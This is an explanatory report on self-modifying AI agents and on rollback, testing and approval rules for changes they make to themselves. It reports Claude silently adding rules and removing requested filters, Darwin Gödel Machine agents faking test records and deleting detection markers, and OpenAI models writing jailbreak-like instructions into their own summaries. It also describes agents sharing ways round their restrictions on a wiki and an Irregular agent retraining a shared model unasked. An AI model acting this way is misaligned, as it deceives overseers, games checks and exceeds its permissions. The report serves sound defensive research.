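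A later pilot tested small models from OpenAI and Anthropic on ten tasks and measured how far each answer moved from the control's in wording and meaning. The memories were 50 general technical questions and answers, with no preference for speed. With the edit reverted but the memories kept, answers from OpenAI's model were on average 78% as far from the control in meaning as answers with both the edit and the memories. The figure for Anthropic's model was 80%. But Tallam compared each control answer only with itself, so the normal difference between two attempts at the same question counted as change. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the effect of retained memories from the effect of adding any text to the model's input.

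Tallam also divides an agent into five layers and gives each a heuristic score from 0 to 1, chosen to illustrate the argument rather than measured.

| Layer | Visibility | Reversibility | Speed of change | Effect on behaviour | Difficulty of governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Later training in good behaviour | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
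| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Persistent memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed during use | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last column is speed × effect × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05). A self-description changes most often, but it gets a low score because people can read it and change it back. Memory scores much higher because a reviewer can read a note without knowing how much it will influence the agent. The reversibility of 0.10 for weights seems too low for a team that saves a copy before each change, but restoring the copy would not remove memories formed under the changed weights.

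### What a tested recovery plan contains

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test both rollback and monitoring before they release a system fully. For an agent, the rollback test should include running the restored version on a fixed set of tasks and comparing its results with those from before the update. The team should also time the rollback, because it can be slow. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

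A rollback plan needs snapshots of the prompt, model version, tools, permissions, memory and search indexes, all taken at the same time so that they are compatible. If the developer does not control the model, the supplier must also keep the old version available. Labelling each note in memory with the agent version that wrote it lets the team remove a faulty version's notes and keep the rest.

Rollback cannot reverse effects outside the agent, so the plan needs compensating actions, such as a refund, a corrected message or a file restored from a backup. The software must record each of the agent's actions when it happens, with the details needed to reverse it, since a restored agent may not remember it. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic compensated by resetting the limits for all subscribers on April 23, because it believed that the bug in idle sessions had also used up customers'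 allowances too quickly.

To prevent duplicates, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the old result if the request was a repeat, and block the request if the amount or recipient had changed. They have not built the system, and the second model could make mistakes.

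Some harm has no adequate compensation. For example, a company cannot make a leaked medical record private again. For actions that could cause such harm, the plan needs an approval step, in which a person checks the exact action before the agent carries it out. The developer has to use this step selectively. If 1% of the refund agent's million daily sessions needed approval for a refund and each check took one minute, reviewers would spend about 167 hours a day checking. Requiring approval only for the largest 1% of those refunds would cut the work to less than two hours.

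## How agents change themselves and what goes wrong

Staged release works when someone decides to deploy a new version, but an agent that modifies itself can change between releases without its developer or deployer noticing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as self-evolution only if it lasts and affects how the agent handles later tasks. For example, a coding agent changes itself when it saves a repair method for reuse, but not when it only repairs a customer's program.

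*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps nothing, while the other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and reuses it in later work. A model trained on records of that work may then learn the same workaround.

All self-modification follows roughly the same loop. The agent gains experience, proposes a change, perhaps tests it, and stores it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the loop as

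θᵢ₊₁ = *f*(θᵢ, τᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

where θᵢ is the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow during task *i*, τᵢ is the record of what it did, and *r*ᵢ is the feedback it received. The function *f* is the procedure that turns these into the agent's next configuration. Any test of the change is part of *f*, and some agents have no such test.

The table runs from the shallowest changes to the deepest.

| What changes | Experience | Proposed change | Usual test | Storage | In shipped products |
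|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Past conversations and ratings | A note or summary | Often none | Files that the agent reads later | Common |
| Instructions | Problems during a long task | A rule for itself | Often none | Notes or configuration files | Claude makes rules for itself; OpenClaw agents can edit their configuration |
| Skills and tools | Solved tasks | A procedure or program | Whether it works on the current task | A library of skills | Possible if the agent can save files and load them later |
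| Harness code | Records of failed tasks | An edit to its own program | A benchmark | A code repository | Possible with open-source agents, often as a proposal to the maintainers |
| Weights | Examples that the agent writes or selects | Further training or a direct edit | A set of test questions | A new copy of the model | Only if the deployer runs open weights and gives the agent access to them |

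### Memory

Shao and colleagues tested a memory method called AgentNet, which saves records of past successes and failures and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for a new task. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory linked an action to good results, but the action was wrong for the new request. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before.

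Given misleading memories, leading models of 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the result does not measure how often such memories form.

In another test, a customer-service agent built up memories over 100 rounds of simulated conversation. The researchers checked it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed safe until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This is a single example, but a trial that ended after 50 rounds would have missed the problem.

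Memories of harmless work can also weaken an agent's refusals. A coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Adding these strategies to its prompt reduced its refusals of requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%. The same advice reduced harmful choices in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

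These figures come from models that developers have since replaced. Gong and colleagues cite newer work on the same problem, including EAL-Bench, which links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. This work extends the 2025 study but does not repeat its measurements on newer models.

A model can also leave itself bad instructions. When a long task fills the space available for a model's input, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into these summaries. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of them affected the model's later behaviour. A training run can involve a vast number of summaries, so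 27 may be a tiny share. But the case shows that bad instructions can appear in an agent's memory without an attacker.

### The rules Claude made for itself

Instructions influence an agent more directly than memories do, because they specify what it should do next. Anthropic attributed some of the November 2026 sabotage complaints to Claude's attachment to rules it had written for itself.

One complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper AI, who was building filters for race and estimated IQ. He wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled the IQ model. Pearl describes the evidence Kozloski posted, in which an agent seemingly agreed to add the race policy, then removed it without reporting it. The product troubled some readers more than Claude's behaviour did.

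Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus called the problem "overcaution" and denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said that users can ask Claude to review and remove these rules, and that Anthropic is working to reduce the problem in future models.

Reddit users offered a different explanation. Many in a thread about Pietro Schirano's complaint reported the same experience with Claude, and they broadly seemed to think the behaviour was anticompetitive. Schirano said he had made a skill called "DoNotSabotage" that sent Claude's work to rival models instead.

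A user could test Anthropic's explanation by deleting the rules and repeating the task in a new session. The problem should usually disappear if a stored rule caused it, whereas a habit from training should return. The public evidence is mostly posts and screenshots, which cannot settle the question.

Even if Anthropic is right, its remedy works only if the user knows that a rule exists. Customers can argue with an agent that openly refuses to build a race filter, or use another product, but if the agent removes the filter without telling them, they may ship a product that does not work as described.

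### Skills and tools

Many agents can write programs, so they can also make their own tools. Monperrus showed this with an agent that started with only one tool, which it could use to create others. When asked to count the public functions in a software package, the agent first made one tool to find the package, another to list its files and a third to count lines.

The agent learns whether a new tool works on the current task, but not whether it will be safe on the next one. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to make a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive that might be malicious.

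Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Either the tool had a security hole, or the agent skipped a necessary check even though the tool was sound. The ranking of the models is unreliable because a single case changes a model's rate by four points, and because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer, was also the judge.

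A tool can also be safe for one kind of data and unsafe for another. One agent made a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

Downloading tools is even riskier. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The six models tested refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the samples. When the researchers told the agents to assess each project's safety first, refusals rose to about 69% for the two models whose results they report. That instruction also needs testing on harmless projects, because an agent that refused every project would score 100% on this test.

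Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool that an agent writes before it enters the library, and having a second model check it again before each new use. They did not test this. The second check matters more in the medical records case, because the tool had no fault when the agent first made it.

Skills written as text can get worse even without a security problem. In Chen's experiment, described earlier, agents that rewrote expert skills without feedback ended up scoring lower than when they started.

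### Harness code and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can edit only its notes cannot repair faults in its harness, the code that runs its tools and orders its steps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an early agent that edited its own harness, raising its score from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appeared a month later. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead.

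The DGM started with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The DGM then tested the new agent and kept it if it ran and could still edit code.

The archive let the DGM return to agents with mediocre scores, since their features might become useful later. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing their work, while the language model stayed the same. Picking the best of about 80 agents by the same score that is reported makes the winner look somewhat better than it is, but luck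 is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise on SWE-bench.

The DGM also found ways to cheat. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that worked on it, reported that some agents faked records of tests they had never run. The researchers then set the DGM the goal of reducing these fake records, which they detected using special markers in the output of real tools. One agent removed the code that printed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change.

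The DGM's procedure for improving itself included a fixed, human-written mechanism that analysed each agent's failures and specified what to improve. This works for coding agents because getting better at coding also makes them better at editing themselves, whereas getting better at a task such as writing poetry does not.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Meta made this part editable as well in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both. Hyperagents matched the DGM's gains on Polyglot and outperformed it at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robot training. Some added persistent memory and a way to track their own performance.

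The researchers then tested meta agents that had developed on paper reviews and robot tasks on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents still produced good task agents, which suggests that they had learned something general about improving agents. In the main experiments, however, people chose the language model, the tests and the rule for selecting which agents to modify.

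*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) builds on the DGM by comparing agents, so that each can diagnose its faults better without running more tasks. This matters because testing can use most of the tokens in a self-improvement run. When Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improve the agent over 17 hours, repeated evaluations used 600 million of the run's billion tokens. The improved agent scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the evaluations used the same tasks as the final score, some of the gain may not carry over to other work. The model submitted its changes as a pull request, which the maintainers can examine before accepting.

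So far, these systems have not achieved runaway self-improvement. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but not that their improvement reliably speeds up.

Harness changes can also make an agent less safe without anyone adding a harmful step. Shao and colleagues used the AFlow method to optimise the order of steps in a coding agent. After 20 rounds, the best workflow generated three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to that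 step lowered the attack success rate only to 77.5%.

### Weights

Changes to weights are the hardest to inspect because people can't read weights as they would a note or a line of code. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edited its own weights directly, and the researchers also tested it on a damaged copy of itself. Only larger models could do this, so more agents may gain the ability as open models grow.

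Models more often change their weights by training on material they produce. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues found that models trained this way became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. When they tracked two small models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

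SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has failed, showed a similar loss. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites. Most of the models in these experiments on updating weights were small, and larger ones may keep more of their safety training.

### Irregular's experiment

In those experiments, researchers set out to train the models. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on September 16, 2026, describes an agent that retrained its own model without being asked.

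Irregular, an AI security company, used one copy of an open-weight model to run a coding agent and another to run an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests, such as adding a column to a table, into an invented query language called kelp. At first, the application answered none of the test queries correctly.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some tests, training software, the model's weights and a way to deploy a new model.

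The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) and replaced the old version. The application and the coding agent used the same weights, so this changed the application and every future copy of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the application itself had a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole process less reliably. A deployer therefore cannot prevent self-training just by leaving it out of the instructions.

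The agent may not have been defying anyone, since fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model an unfamiliar language and the researchers had given the agent everything it needed. The case for training was also unusually strong, because the application failed every query in a language its model had never seen. Most faults in working software would give an agent less reason to change the model.

The side effects are more worrying than the choice of repair. Irregular showed that the new model could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the source, so a company could delete a customer's record and still have a model that reveals it. Self-modification also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

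This risk mainly concerns organisations that host their own models, reuse one model for several jobs and let a coding agent deploy changes. An agent that uses a hosted model can damage its own memory or tools, but it normally cannot access the developer's weights.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

A poor learning signal can mislead an agent even when the agent isn't gaming it. The customer-service agent did what its ratings rewarded, but the ratings were a poor measure of the company's interests. Chance can mislead an agent too. If an agent tries 80 useless changes and keeps any that pass a test that wrongly passes 5% of such changes, it will keep four on average. Claude's rules may be an example of a poor signal outside the laboratory, if Claude drew the wrong lesson from something it encountered during a task. But Anthropic has said only that Claude clings to the rules and hasn't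 explained why it writes them.

Gaming the test is a different problem from a poor signal, because the agent raises its score without doing the task better. Larger test sets help with a poor signal, but they would not have stopped the DGM agent that deleted the markers. Stopping it required a test that it could not edit.

OpenAI's agents provide an example of gaming on the public internet. According to TechSpot, researchers found that the agents used DseWiki, an obscure German wiki, as a message board from May 11 to July 2, 2026. The researchers catalogued 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names. They believe the agents were doing timed web-search tasks and should have had read-only access to the internet. The agents pooled answers and predicted upcoming questions.

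The wiki is also the clearest case of spread between agents, since they used it to share ways around their restrictions. None of them had to change its own memory or code. The wiki served as a shared memory, so clearing one agent's notes would not have removed what it had posted for others.

*Agents of Chaos* reports unsafe practices spreading on a smaller scale. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. According to a summary of the paper, the agents had persistent memory and could edit their own configuration files. The agents used real email accounts and chat channels, so the setting was closer to ordinary use than a benchmark, but some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

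It can be hard to prove that a fault spread from one agent to another. Gong and colleagues point out that two agents with the same fault may have learned it separately or inherited it from the same model. They also cite research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that shows no visible sign of it. A developer would therefore have to test the second model directly to find the problem.

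The evidence that self-modification weakens later checks comes mainly from experiments. Suppose a company uses the same open-weight model to write and review updates. If the agent retrains that model and makes it less cautious, the reviewer also becomes less cautious and may approve a next update that the old reviewer would have rejected. Gong and colleagues call a change in the standard of judgement "evaluator drift". A fixed set of tests would not drift this way, but it can miss some faults, and an agent that keeps whatever passes will tend to accumulate them.

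## Approving changes that an agent proposes to itself

An agent that can edit its own tests can make any change pass, so researchers propose letting the agent suggest changes to itself but not approve them. A person, an ordinary program or another AI system would test each change and decide whether to accept it, and the agent must not be able to rewrite or replace that approver.

Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to propose new skills but not to edit its security tests or widen its own permissions. They want the strictest separation for changes to the evaluator, the person or software that judges updates, because such a change affects every later decision.

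The rule partly defends against cheating, such as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted the markers used to detect its fake test records. It also helps with agents that are not cheating. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a new rule for themselves after a failure. Software outside the agent's control then replayed up to three sessions with that kind of failure and up to two in which some part of the work had gone well. It admitted the new rule only if a score on the failure rose by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no score in any replayed session fell by that much.

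The software rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. An agent that checked only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have kept all 211.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built around the same separation. The agent can propose edits to its prompts, tools, skills and memory, but a program called the kernel holds the scoring software, the hidden test data and the budget. The kernel rejects an edit if performance falls by more than 0.03 on either familiar or unfamiliar tasks, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the old version's. A person must review any edit that improves performance by more than 0.3, which is sensible because such a jump may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the test. Agents in this system exploited lenient scoring of their research four times,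 usually within one round. However, the kernel has barely been tried on self-modification. The system tried once to adopt a playbook of advice it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected it because of its cost.

### When a person must approve

People cannot review every note an agent writes, so a developer has to decide which changes software may approve alone. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose two conditions, based on a platform at the AI company Uniphore that automatically improves its customers' agents. Someone must have kept the old version and measured how well the automatic evaluator agrees with a trusted one. Otherwise, a person decides.

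Wang and Qi tested the first condition on simulated airline customer service. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its old behaviour, within normal variation. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write a replacement, three attempts left the agent with different outcomes on about 16% of tasks, more than chance would explain. Their platform therefore lets edits to prompts, tools and skills go live without a person's approval. Changes to weights still need a person because, although the platform keeps the old weights, only an AI judge is available to approve new ones. Wang and Qi did not test the rule on skills, tools or weights.

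*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter. It advises that a person approve each skill before it enters the production library, and that current products not let agents change their own weights. Wang and Qi's own results support this caution. While three approved prompt changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks improved as got worse, so the average hardly changed. Restoring the old prompt would not have helped a customer whose booking the agent had already cancelled.

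How easily an edit can be undone is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Lonkar sorts changes by their possible consequences instead. Rewording a message is low risk, changing how the agent retrieves memories or routes tasks is medium, and changing access to sensitive data, payments or safety controls is high. The developer sets the level before testing, so that nobody can lower it after seeing a good score. A higher level can require stricter limits, a smaller canary release or a person's approval. The table shows one way to apply these proposals.

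| Change | Test before use | Software may approve | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Check the source, and rerun tasks that use the note | A customer's preferred report format | A note that the agent has permission to do something |
| Skills | Run the skill in a sandbox on ordinary and hostile inputs | A procedure for reversible work with tools the agent already has | A procedure for payments, medical advice or legal work |
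| Harness code | Compare the whole agent with the old version | A better way to search files | Any change to permissions, records, tests or the approval software |
| Weights | Run all capability and safety tests, and save the old weights | None | Every change |

Changes to memory need care because an agent can turn one bad experience into a general rule. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) recommends that conflicting evidence lower the agent's confidence in a note, and that training data for new weights include outside evidence or human corrections. The developer must also control access to the weights. Irregular's agent retrained a shared model without being asked, and the developer could not have enforced an approval rule if the agent could still deploy the result on its own.

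Some changes give an agent new powers without altering its permissions. A coding agent that installs a software package, for example, can then do anything the package can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them until someone authorises the agent again. An agent that saves notes to its memory all day would keep losing its credentials. The paper's other suggestion, to require new authorisation only after a significant change in what the agent can do, seems more practical, though someone would still have to define which changes are significant.

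### Lonkar's acceptance rule

Lonkar's method is the most fully worked-out proposal for deciding whether an agent may keep a change. It has six steps:

1. The developer freezes the proposed version, called the candidate, and fixes the measures and limits before the final tests.
2. The evaluator tests the candidate on fresh tasks that nobody used to design it. If the agent sees the results and revises the candidate, the revision needs new tasks.
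3. The candidate must beat the current version by a set amount on at least one main goal.
4. On every protected ability, the candidate may lose no more than a set amount compared with a fixed reference version.
5. The candidate must meet fixed constraints, such as limits on permissions, data access and spending. A high score cannot make up for breaking one.
6. The developer tries the candidate in a canary release, during which the agent may not change itself further.

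If the tests leave the result uncertain, the old version stays.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on an evaluator, often another language model, which may score work too highly. For example, an AI judge might give higher scores to answers that sound more confident after an update but are no more accurate. Lonkar therefore adds a calibration sample, in which a more trusted procedure scores the same work. This could be an exact computer check or human judges who do not know which version they are judging. The evaluator's optimism is the gain it reports minus the gain the trusted procedure finds.

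The candidate has to pass on a lower bound, a cautious estimate of its true gain:

lower bound = observed gain − sampling error − upper estimate of the evaluator's optimism

In symbols,

*L* = *d* − √[2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*] − (*w* + √[8 ln(1/*e*) / *m*])

where *d* is the average gain the evaluator reports on *n* fresh tasks, *w* is its average optimism on *m* calibration tasks, and *e* is the accepted chance of error for each of the two estimates. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gain can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Optimism is the difference between two gains and can lie between −2 and 2, which is why its margin is twice as wide for the same number of tasks.

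To keep useless changes from passing by luck over many attempts, Lonkar divides a single error budget, α, among all the candidates the agent will ever propose:

*e* = 3α / (π² *j*² *R*)

Here *j* is the candidate's place in the sequence and *R* is the number of measures. Each candidate gets a smaller share than the one before, and the shares never add up to more than α, however many changes the agent proposes.

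### A worked example

Suppose a developer sets a total error budget of 5% and uses two measures, one for a goal and one for a protected ability. The developer collects 5,000 samples of each kind for each measure and requires a gain of at least 0.05 on the goal.

For candidate 1, *e* is about 0.0076. The margin for sampling error is 0.044 and the margin for optimism is 0.088. If the evaluator reports a gain of 0.25 and the calibration sample shows no optimism, the lower bound is

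0.25 − 0.044 − 0.088 ≈ 0.12

and the candidate passes this test. For candidate 10, the margins grow to 0.062 and 0.123, so the same result leaves a lower bound of about 0.065. From candidate 23 on, a gain of 0.25 would no longer be enough, and the developer would have to collect more samples.

Now suppose that candidate 1 is harmful, with a true effect of −0.10, but the evaluator overrates it by 0.25 and so reports a gain of 0.15. A naive bound subtracts only the sampling margin of 0.044, which leaves about +0.11, so the candidate passes. The corrected bound also subtracts the measured optimism of 0.25 and its margin of 0.088, which gives about −0.23, so the candidate fails.

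### Limiting accumulated decline

Lonkar compares every candidate with the same reference version so that small losses don't add up over many updates. If the limit on losses is two points, the tenth update, like the first, must score no more than two points below that reference.

The developer will eventually need a new reference, perhaps because a supplier is retiring the old one's model. If it simply adopted the current version, the allowed losses would start again from a lower level. Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh tasks and has its own limit on losses. The total decline since the original reference can then be no greater than

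ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ*ₖ*

where ε is the loss allowed against the present reference and each ρ is the loss allowed in one bridge test. With a two-point limit on updates and three bridge tests of one point each, an ability can fall by at most five points in total.

Like the acceptance rule, the limit can fail with a probability of up to α. It also applies only to abilities that the developer consistently measures the same way, on the same kind of task. The developer has to run the bridge test while the old reference still works.

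Tallam adds that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing. A weekly check of an agent's instructions comes too late if its memory adapts to a bad instruction within a day.

### Lonkar's simulation

Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns for each combination of settings. Each campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be beneficial (a true effect of +0.25) or harmful (−0.10). When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, the naive rule admitted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the naive rule failed almost every time it could. Raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference, because a larger sample did not remove the evaluator's bias.

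The corrected rule admitted no harmful candidates in any of these campaigns. With 5,000 samples of each kind, it admitted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial candidates, depending on the evaluator's optimism, but with 20,000 it admitted all of them. The correction was unnecessary when the evaluator's optimism was zero or 0.10, because the naive rule also admitted no harmful candidates at those levels.

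The simulation drew its scores from distributions that Lonkar chose. No real agent took part, so the results show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real evaluators score this generously or whether a company could afford the tests.

### The cost of strict tests

The most obvious objection is the number of samples required. Lonkar calculates how many tasks a developer using three measures would need to be confident of admitting a candidate that beats its threshold by 0.10. The first candidate requires about 16,900 fresh tasks and 67,700 calibration tasks per measure. By the hundredth, the total per measure rises to about 232,000 tasks. If human judges spent five minutes on each calibration task, they would need about 5,600 hours to complete one measure for the first candidate.

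Protecting existing abilities can require even more samples. Lonkar's simulation allowed a protected ability to fall by 0.20, which few businesses would accept. In the worked example, reducing the allowed loss to 0.02 would require about 220,000 samples of each kind for candidate 1 to pass, assuming no observed change in that ability and no measured optimism.

If an exact computer check can score every task, the developer needs no separate evaluator or calibration sample, and the number of fresh tasks falls from 220,000 to about 24,000. Lonkar also notes that the formulas assume the worst case, and that a fixed limit on the number of candidates or a less conservative formula could reduce the sample. For a low-risk change to a note or a message, a developer could reasonably use a much less demanding test and keep the full method for changes that could do serious harm.

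Tayebati and colleagues used a cheaper test that replayed at most five sessions for each proposed rule. Total spending was still 1.72 times that of the unmodified agents, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for an evaluation after each step. Average task scores rose in all 16 comparisons, but only two gains were clearly larger than chance. The experiment included no agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the approval step.

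Tests that take little effort can also approve too much. In the four runs on command-line tasks, the software could not replay old sessions, so it checked whether the failure returned in the next three sessions. It rejected no rules in those runs. A strict test may reject too much. In *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes checks for agents' work, a 32-round improvement process accepted only two changes, both by round 4. The process may have stopped producing good changes, or the test may have been rejecting them, and the count alone cannot show which.

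### Harms that nobody measures

Even an unlimited number of samples would not reveal damage to something the developer does not measure, as Lonkar accepts. Rare disasters barely affect an average score, so the developer should use the fixed constraints in step 5 to forbid actions such as deleting a database. It can do this only for disasters it has thought of.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also do damage together. In one run by Tayebati and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna collected rules while it worked through 168 tasks with everyday apps. It scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the run but 0.016 lower in the last quarter, by which time its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed its own test. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much text to search.

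The system retested the whole set of rules, but only on recorded failures and only for drops of at least 0.05. Three of the five runs that the researchers tracked in this way improved over time, so decline is not inevitable. Lonkar's fixed reference is designed for this problem, but the test would probably have missed a loss of 0.016, which is much smaller than the margins in the worked example. Limiting the number of active rules would take less work, though nobody in this study tried it.

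### Evaluators with the agent's blind spots

A separate evaluator gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Gong and colleagues warn that two models may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, and that giving them different prompts does not make them independent.

Wang and Qi found that an evaluator on their own platform had partly stopped working without anyone noticing. The evaluator, an AI judge, was supposed to give lower scores to training data dominated by a few kinds of task. In the setting the platform used, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. The same fault appeared in nine of the 37 configurations they tested, and none of the nine produced an error message. Two larger models given the same data did respond to the imbalance.

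They recommend removing the feature that the judge is supposed to assess and checking whether the score changes. They also replaced the vague instruction with an exact one that capped the score at 0.10 if one kind of task made up more than half of the data. On matched data, the judge kept to that cap in all 30 runs, compared with none under the old wording.

Ganesan combined several checks in three fully autonomous runs. One agent wrote the scoring program for a research problem, the kernel tested it on known cases, a second agent attacked it, and a third checked the final answer without seeing it. In one run, the score still pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught the mistake.

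Lonkar's calibration can correct an evaluator that is too generous, but only if the trusted procedure is sound and the calibration tasks resemble the real ones. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25 on the final test but by only 0.05 on the calibration tasks. The corrected rule admitted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 samples of each kind. Where an exact computer check exists, it avoids much of this risk. For work such as legal advice, the developer must rely on human judges, who can also be wrong.

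### Reviewers who approve by habit

A reviewer who approves every request adds delay without adding safety, and the number of requests makes such blanket approval likely. Agents in the 16 runs by Tayebati and colleagues proposed 2,306 rules, or about 144 per run. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each rule would need 12 hours per run and would probably soon start skimming.

The best response is to ask people to review fewer changes. If software first rejects changes that fail their tests and approves low-risk ones that pass, the reviewer sees only the few that could do serious harm. The reviewer should also see what the change did in testing, because the text of a harmful skill may look harmless. A company could check its reviewers by occasionally submitting a change it knows to be harmful and seeing whether anyone objects, much as Wang and Qi checked their judge.

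### What shipped products require

Some products let agents change themselves without approval unless the user turns on an approval requirement. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, can create, edit and delete its own skills, and according to the company's *Skills System*, it does so without approval by default. A user can turn on a setting that holds each change until someone approves it, and a similar setting covers memory. The reviewer can read the exact edits, but can also approve all pending changes with one command. A separate scanner can look for dangerous patterns. Neither the scanner nor the approval step measures whether a skill makes the agent better or worse.

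Anthropic offers the choice more openly. In May 2026 it released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can let the process update memory automatically or review the changes first. The legal AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. That gives developers a strong reason to use it, but does not show how often it stores something harmful. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can also make a shared memory read-only, see which agent and session produced a note, and return to an earlier version.

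The research framework *EvoAgent* (2026) is stricter about skills, which its agents can read and propose but never write directly.

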